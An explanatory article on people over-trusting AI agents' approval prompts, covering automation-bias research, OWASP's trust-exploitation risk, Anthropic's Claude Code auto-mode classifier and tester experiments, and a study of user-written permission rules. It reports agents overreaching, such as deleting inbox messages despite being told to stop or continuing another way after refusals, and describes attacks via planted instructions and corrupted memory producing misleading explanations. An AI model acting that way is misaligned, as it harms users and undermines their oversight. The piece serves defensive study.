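# Over-reliance on persuasive AI agents and social engineering through their interfaces

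## How people come to trust an agent too much

Over-reliance on an AI agent means accepting its output or request when a check would have shown that it should be rejected. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to take actions on a person's behalf, such as sending messages, buying things, deleting files or running commands. Since some of these actions are hard to undo, many agents stop before taking them and display an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the action. Approval prompts are a form of human oversight, which lets people understand, correct or stop an AI system. They work only if the person can tell a good request from a bad one, but often the person knows only what the agent has written about the action. This makes the prompt a natural place for social engineering, which in security means getting someone to do or reveal something through deception or pressure,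 without breaking a technical barrier.

Bharat Joshi, a director of a logistics company, described one such request in a column for the Hindustan Times. A friend of his was trying out Instinct, an invite-only assistant that runs inside an ordinary messaging app. When the friend tested it with questions, it gave him his in-laws' home address and his own national ID and tax numbers. He then asked it to move money between two of his bank accounts. It replied that the transfer needed his authorisation and sent a link in the chat for him to approve it, which he did not click.

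As far as the two men could establish, Instinct is a legitimate product, and most people would want an assistant to stop before making a transfer. But people have also spent years learning to recognise a familiar sender with personal details and a link as a sign of fraud, and Joshi's point is that nothing on the screen distinguished this legitimate message from a scam. The story is second-hand and nobody lost money, but it shows how easily people can mistake knowledge for trustworthiness. Someone who knows a man's tax number and his in-laws' address is usually his accountant or his brother. When an app has the same facts, he learns only that it has access to his data, which has no bearing on whether the link is safe.

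### Where a bad request comes from

A request that the user should refuse can arise in three ways. The agent may have made a mistake or overreached, meaning that it went beyond what the user asked for, such as by proposing to delete the archive when the user wanted a tidier mailbox. An outsider may have influenced the agent by planting instructions in something it read, such as a web page or an email. Or the company that operates the agent may have built it to steer users, for example toward making a purchase or sharing more personal information than the task needs.

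The prompt can look the same whether the agent has made a mistake, an outsider has influenced it, or the operator is steering the user, but the user needs different help in each case. An agent's explanation of its own mistaken plan will often contain the mistake, and a careful reader may spot it. If an outsider has influenced the explanation, it may repeat the outsider's false claims, so reading it more closely does little good and the user needs a fact from another source. If the operator is steering the user, the wording and layout of the prompt may be part of the problem. Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example through false urgency, and developers who test their models try to measure the two separately.

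### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists described most of the weaknesses behind over-trust in AI agents long before anyone had one. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A user whose remaining job is to press Allow is in roughly that position. Parasuraman and Riley argued that such abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, and warned that large individual differences make it hard to predict who will rely on a machine and when.

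The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of the misuse of automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts how the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. It compares the crew with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation. Telling people to trust machines less would have helped the ship's crew but not the mill operators. People's trust should match how reliable the system is at the task in hand.

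Automation bias and complacency both lead people to rely too much on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is the failure to closely monitor a system that usually works. Researchers typically studied the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed a joint explanation based on attention. The paper found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Anyone who uses an agent is in much the same position, since people delegate a task so they can work on something else.

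Automation bias and complacency show up in different kinds of failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a decision aid had been working correctly. Wrong advice at that point triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. An agent can fail in both ways. It can recommend a harmful action, or it can act without showing a prompt. A user who has come to expect a prompt before anything serious will take its absence as a sign that nothing serious is happening.

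### Repeated warnings and rare targets

Psychologists use the term habituation for people's declining response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. With agents, this takes the form of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many prompts, most of them harmless. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, and traced the false alarms to designers who ignore the base rate, or how common the danger is.

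A warning system can seem accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the system flags 99 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Fewer than two warnings in a hundred are then correct, so a user who has seen many of them has good reason to start clicking through them.

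People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they aren't tired of warnings. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a noisy background. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a display had none. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists road hazards, baggage images and mammograms among the searches where it appears.

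People miss very rare targets even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Experts miss rare targets too. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal screening workflow over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers.

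Researchers still dispute why people miss rare targets. Haste seems to explain some of the misses, because searchers can catch their own mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on tests of 60 people, with targets appearing in 10 or 50 percent of trials. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift of criterion, a change in how much evidence a person demands before reporting a target. The cause matters for design because an undo button should help a good deal if people are hasty, but people whose minds are wandering may not notice their mistakes.

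Attempts to help people detect rare targets in visual search have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and several co-workers tried seven remedies, including pairing two searchers and forcing slower answers. The only one that raised detection was adding bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and searchers got feedback, but it also raised false alarms. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be to mix practice requests into the real ones, but users might then refuse more of the good requests too.

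None of these figures applies directly to agents. Spotting a tool in a cluttered photograph is different from judging a sentence that proposes a bank transfer, and a well-written prompt can make a dangerous action stand out in a way that luggage does not. The direction of the effect should still carry over, because an agent that is nearly always right rarely makes harmful requests.

### Fluent explanations and human-like manners

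An agent's prompt usually comes with reasons. Clear, well-organised reasons used to take some effort and knowledge to write, so readers had grounds for treating good prose as a sign of competence. A language model can write them as easily for a bad plan as for a sound one. There is little direct evidence of how far this misleads people. In *Chatting with Online Agent*, an undergraduate honours thesis, Zhang (2024) asked participants to think aloud about texts of varying fluency and found that they favoured the fluent ones, whether the texts were labelled as human or AI. The study was small and qualitative, and it doesn't show how much fluency would sway a reader with money at stake.

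People also tend to apply human social norms to machines with human traits. Anthropomorphic design encourages this by giving a system a name, a personality, expressed feelings or a life story. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti explains why this might lead to misplaced trust. Displays of certain emotions reliably indicate trustworthiness in people, so we have learned rules of thumb for judging others by them. We apply the same rules to AI systems built for social interaction, which can produce the same displays, even though these may not indicate trustworthiness in a machine.

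The argument comes from a philosopher and isn't backed by measurements. Its weakness is that people might learn to discount warmth from a machine, as they do with a salesman. But they would have to overcome a lifetime habit of trusting warmth while using a system whose makers may benefit if they don't.

### A model of what gets through

A simple formula helps to keep these effects apart:

harmful actions let through = N × p × (1 − d)

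N is the number of approval prompts in a given period, p is the share that are for harmful actions, and d is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions the reviewer refuses.

A hypothetical office assistant shows its user 200 prompts a week, 1 percent of them harmful. If the user catches 80 percent of the harmful ones, 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4 get through each week, or two every five weeks.

Suppose the maker now has the assistant ask before every trivial step as well, which raises N to 1,000. The 800 extra prompts are all harmless, so there are still two harmful requests a week, and p falls to 0.2 percent. If the user still caught 80 percent of the harmful requests, an average of 0.4 a week would get through, as before (1,000 × 0.002 × 0.2). But the user is now answering five times as many prompts, and harmful ones are five times as rare among them, so habituation and the low-prevalence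 effect both lower d. If d falls to 50 percent, one harmful action a week gets through, two and a half times as many as under the less strict design.

That example favors the old design because the added prompts covered nothing dangerous. Suppose instead that the old design also let one more harmful action a week go ahead with no prompt at all, for a total of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The new design shows the user all three harmful actions. If the user catches a share d of them, 3 × (1 − d) get through, which is fewer than before as long as d is above about 53 percent. Whether an extra prompt is worth having depends on how much harm it brings under review and how much attention it takes away from the other prompts.

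A fall in p is a problem when it happens only because harmless prompts have been added, while the number of harmful ones stays the same. If p falls because the agent errs less, the agent does less damage overall, even if its user grows careless. With the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured, 1,000 displays yield 35 missed targets at 50 percent prevalence and 3 at 1 percent.

The formula is crude because it gives a wrong calendar entry the same weight as an emptied bank account and leaves out the harm of refusing good actions. It also assumes one d for all prompts, but an attacker who can influence the wording of a request will try to make it harder to refuse than an honest error. d is hard to observe, and the approval rate, which a company can count easily, is a poor substitute because, with p at 0.2 percent, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8 percent of prompts and someone who never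 reads them approves 100 percent.

### OWASP's category for misplaced trust

Security engineers now list the problem as a separate risk. In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes lists of the main risks in various kinds of software, released one for AI agents that includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" as category ASI09. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributing researchers, practitioners and companies, and a review board that included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

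Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe the problem as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, adds that attackers exploit users' over-trust through deception, emotional manipulation or "fake explainability" to obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals. In his example, an assistant reports that a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. But the assistant relied on an entry in its stored memory that someone had corrupted, and the finance operator approves a fraud. The operator could have read the explanation carefully and still approved the payment, because the explanation itself was false, but a phone call to the supplier might have exposed the fraud.

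How often this happens is unclear. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that the risks on the list "are not theoretical", and they attach a named incident or exploit to six of the ten categories, but not to ASI09. There may be a reason for this other than rarity. SecureFlag points out that the human performs the final, auditable action, so the logs show that the user approved it and the agent's part is hard to detect afterwards. SecureFlag also counts unsafe designs among the causes, which includes operators who build an agent to steer its users, while Sotiropoulos's definition covers only attackers.

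TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) picks out remedies from the framework, including human oversight and "least agency", the principle that an agent should get only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Human oversight depends on d, the term in the formula that an ASI09 attacker tries to lower. Least agency reduces the number of harmful actions an agent can propose, and it works even when the user is not paying attention.

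## Approval prompts in a coding agent

A programmer who works with an AI agent may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. The most detailed figures on how programmers answer them come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a prompt before most actions that change files, run shell commands or use the network.

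Claude Code users approve nearly all approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 percent. If Anthropic measured the rate the same way both times, the share of refusals fell by more than half in under five months. This could be because the agent made fewer bad requests or because users paid less attention.

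Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it grants that most of the requests were probably safe. For comparison, it reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent. But a user may reject a sound plan because they would rather build the thing another way, and few people have such preferences about a command that runs some tests. The gap between 39 and 3 percent probably reflects these preferences as well as differences in attention.

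Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. Claude Code lets them write allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any script in a general-purpose language such as Python, though its wording is unclear about whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing any script is nearly equivalent to allowing any command, because a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether.

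Under manual approval, many of a coding agent's actions still run without anyone approving them. A user who has allowed every Python script sees fewer prompts, but the missing ones include some of the most dangerous. For that user, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is often no reviewer.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command never ran.

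Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in the user's place, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Approval fatigue probably explains some of the decline over a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The post doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when to swap it in. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts before the swap, the late group would have contained more of them.

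Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low detection rate, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may not have understood it, may not have expected danger, or may not have cared. By the end of a session, testers refused a dangerous command 5 percent of the time, while ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all prompts. The groups and settings differ, but the similar rates suggest that by then the testers were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

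Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. So testers and auto mode must both have stopped 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither stopped 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
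| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is six more than auto mode would have stopped alone, because the testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode allowed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

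How far this carries over to working developers is less certain. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing at risk, so they had little reason to study a prompt. Some may have approved the command because they assumed it could do no harm in a test environment. That would fit the survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where 82.2 percent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

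Anthropic also sells the product, and people use an agent more when they can leave it running for hours. In the same post, the company advertises that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25 percent more code changes. This commercial interest isn't a reason to disbelieve the counts, and a gap as wide as 13.6 against 89 percent would remain even after allowing for a good deal of bias. A developer guarding her own database might well refuse these commands more often than the testers did, but she would have to refuse more than six times as often to match auto mode.

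### A reviewer that never reads the agent's reasons

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets the agent read files, search them, and edit those inside the project folder without a check. The user can review and undo the edits later. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block each action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action.

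The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Anthropic removes the agent's comments on those commands so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider might have planted instructions. When Anthropic put this material back in, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. When it removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the least overreach but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

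This is almost the opposite of an ordinary approval prompt, which relies on the agent's own account. Designers could apply the idea to human reviewers by showing the user's original request next to the exact command and leaving out the agent's argument for running it. Many users wouldn't understand the command, though, and would need an explanation that the agent hadn't written.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic writes that it tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

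### False alarms

The 89 percent means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands but been useless. The August post doesn't give this rate for the experiment. The March post reports that the full system blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 actions from the daily work of Anthropic's employees. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent.

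The second check, which removes most of these false alarms, also misses more harmful actions. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code overreached. The filter alone missed 6.6 percent of them, and the full system missed 17 percent, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. The full system missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

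Real overreach is probably harder to spot than an unrelated dangerous command, as in the tester experiment, because an overreaching agent is doing something that resembles the user's task. Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Neither post measures how well such a person does.

Combining the figures gives a rough idea of the workload, although they come from different tests and perhaps different versions of the classifier. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions that need review, and 100 of them are harmful. Auto mode would block 89 of the harmful actions and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. The agent handles most of these mistakes without the user, because it receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. Claude Code returns to manual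 approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A person may be more useful reviewing only the actions that auto mode blocks. About 18 percent of the actions they reviewed would then be harmful (out of 489), instead of 0.1 percent, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The reviewer could approve the harmless actions and confirm the other refusals. But the 11 harmful actions that auto mode allowed would still go ahead without a prompt.

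### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

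This evidence comes from real work, unlike that of the tester experiment, but it is weaker in other respects. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. A model did the grading, and the post doesn't give the number of sessions. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, the rates also depend on what the safety systems flag. For example, each mode could have 1,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged those ten plus 150 harmless sessions in manual mode and 400 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3 percent (10/160) for manual and 2.4 percent (10/410) for auto, even though the two modes were equally safe. There is no sign that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

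Two outside organisations tested auto mode under contract with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to find auto mode's weak points. Auto mode missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a comparable automated reviewer. Auto mode contributed little to the Claude result, because the models themselves resisted almost all the attacks. With approval prompts bypassed and no extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent.

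The day after the August post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed with its main argument that asking people to click OK every few steps won't keep them safe and that auto mode is a better solution. He also pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about planted instructions than about accidents, and he wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem of planted instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is close to the principle of least agency that OWASP recommends.

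Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since tested auto mode independently in *Shall We Approve?*, though with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic ships. Harmful outcomes remained common on two benchmarks. They measured false alarms on one of the two, where auto mode blocked only 3.9 percent of the harmless tasks.

### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Some gave more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

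In interviews, participants gave some of the reasons. One felt that careful review defeated the purpose of a fast assistant, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. A third said they had three hours to deliver something and read nothing. Bored or rushed users click the same button as users who have considered the request, so the researchers warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a user's settled preference.

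Most respondents also said they check some requests more closely than others, with 76.6 percent doing so when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent when a request is unexpected. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding task ought to meet both conditions, yet 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved one. Practitioners may be more careful in their own projects than hired testers are, or they may overrate their own care. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it relies on self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities.

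In the full sample, 62.6 percent of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. To verify an agent's work, 73.9 percent review its changes by hand, and 67 percent check its logs or reasoning. But 42.1 percent of those who answered the permission questions sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or the amount of it.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Agents look for alternatives by design, which is useful when the user objects only to a particular command. But if the user objects to the aim, the agent has continued despite the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people refuse a whole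 approach as well as a single action, and having prompts state whether an action can be undone.

### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). All Claude Code users could choose it by 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already picked another default might see one prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers kept manual approval unless they chose otherwise.

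That exception has since ended for the main ways of using the agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward on every plan, unless a setting overrides it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says a project's settings files can't switch auto mode on, so the author of downloaded code can't make that choice for the user.

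On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organisations. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the figures it published in August cover only coding work in Claude Code, and the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate comes from its own staff. Auto mode can let edits inside a project through without review because a mistaken edit to code is usually easy to reverse. An email to a client is not, and the published tests don't establish how often auto mode would block one that shouldn't be sent.

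Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in its documentation it recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. According to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026), later updates also made some checks stricter. Since 6 November, Claude Code has asked the user or refused when certain set-ups prevent Anthropic's servers from checking an action, whereas it previously fell back on a built-in classifier. Since 30 October, users who want to overrule a block have been able to approve the action only if they can read it in full.

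## Permission rules written by users

Standing rules can also reduce the number of approval prompts. The user decides once which kinds of action an agent may take, and separate software enforces that decision. Claude Code's allow-rules work this way, but they name commands and programming languages, which mean little to someone who wants help with email and travel. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, on people with no professional software background.

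Separate software that enforces a user's permission rule can block an action whatever the agent does, while an instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

In August 2026 Yan recruited US adults through an online testing service, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 of them. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the day's stated tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by proposing to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet,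 post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the user. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

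The automated reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the user and never blocked anything. So the second group's results measure people's decisions, unlike the figures for Claude Code's auto mode, where the model blocks actions itself.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
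| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, their rate of stopping overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People asked to approve each action still allowed 94.1 percent of the required actions, so their higher rate did not come from refusing everything.

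Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later sent new recruits only to the group with its own rules, which had fewer people. This could have biased the comparison if the later recruits were more permissive. But when Yan excluded them, the gaps grew to 25.0 and 19.0 points.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people also had to spend time writing them. The adjusted saving in total time was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6 seconds. Yan expects the savings to add up over longer use, because people write the rules only once.

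### Why "ask" gave so little protection

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Almost half of the participants chose "ask" in all four categories. An "ask" rule leaves the user with the same prompt as before, although it looks like a cautious middle option.

The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and users approved 133 of them. Users therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

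The categories were coarse, which probably made "ask" more attractive. A rule never to spend money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any of them, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". This was reasonable, because they couldn't have known what the tasks would require when they wrote the rule.

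Users who wrote their own rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40.3 percent in the per-action group and 46.1 percent with automated review. Their approval rate was the highest for each of the seven actions. This is hard to explain. Some of the difference is selection, because people with a "never" rule for an action don't see the prompt, which leaves more permissive people to answer it. But even if every action settled by a rule had counted as a refusal, the group would have approved 133 of 245, or 54 percent. Fatigue and the rarity of overreach don't explain the high rate either, since these users saw fewer prompts than the per-action group and a larger share of those prompts were overreach.

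People who have chosen "ask" may feel they have already taken their precaution, and so treat the prompt as a sign that the rule is working. Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so this is a guess. In 56 cases, a prompt proposed an overreach action that matched something the participant had said, before the day began, that an assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of these actions. They may have found a $12 insurance policy more acceptable than optional purchases in general. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so their own impressions didn't reflect the weaker protection.

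Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A rule such as "Ask me before spending money" covers only what the agent may do. If the user asked for a ride and the agent proposes buying a lounge pass, the permission prompt could show the purchase next to the original request. Yan suggests showing people which actions would need their approval under an "ask" setting, and turning repeated decisions into narrower rules. For example, after a user has approved several messages to one recipient, an assistant could offer to send messages to that person automatically. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

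Rules also need software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their descriptions, and used it to simulate "never" rules. The simulated rules failed to block 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the rest. The experiment with 113 people used fixed, hand-checked categories, so in a real product the classifier's errors would add to the users' own.

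### Why these users refused more than the coding testers

Yan's per-action group stopped 59.6 percent of the overreach, while the coding testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap.

Bad requests were far more common in Yan's experiment, at 7 in 18, than in the coding test, where each tester saw a single dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The mammography experiment described earlier gives some idea of how much this matters. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) report that radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers in their daily work, where about 1 percent of cases were positive, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where half were positive. The second session took place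 in a laboratory, so prevalence wasn't the only difference.

Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, implies that if rarity had shifted Yan's participants as much as it shifted the radiologists, their refusal rate would have fallen from 59.6 to about 34 percent. With the larger shift that Wolfe and colleagues measured in their laboratory search task, it would have fallen to about 24 percent. Rarity could therefore explain more than half of the gap. This may be an overestimate. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their answers, and people who approve a bad request often get none.

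The wording differed too. Yan's participants read a plain sentence that gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and saw the tool's technical name only if they clicked for more information. The coding testers had to recognise the danger in a command, and someone who doesn't know what a command does can only guess, however carefully they read it. Neither experiment varied the wording, so how much it contributed is unknown.

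Yan's participants also knew the assigned tasks and only had to judge whether each action fitted them. The instructions compared their job to supervising a new assistant. The coding testers were busy with their assigned coding tasks and didn't know that the study was about their approvals. According to *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognise phishing emails, telling participants the aim of an experiment and testing them in a laboratory both tend to raise suspicion.

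Yan may have accidentally raised participants' vigilance further. Before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of these described things the user hadn't asked for, such as buying an optional pass or reading private messages, and they covered six of the seven overreach actions. Only 4 of 34 people in the per-action group (12 percent) refused the seventh, a call to the airport. That is close to the coding testers' rate, while the same group refused 68 percent of the other six actions. The call was also the most harmless of the seven, so the difference doesn't prove that the questions primed people, but it is a reason to expect less vigilance from users who haven't just answered them.

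The difference in severity has the opposite effect, because the coding testers approved clearly dangerous commands, whereas some of Yan's participants may have wanted the insurance. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the user was happy with it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some approvals in Yan's experiment were therefore probably preferences rather than mistakes. Even so, the 59.6 percent looks like a generous estimate for everyday use, where overreach is rarer and users are thinking about other things.

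### A formula for when to ask

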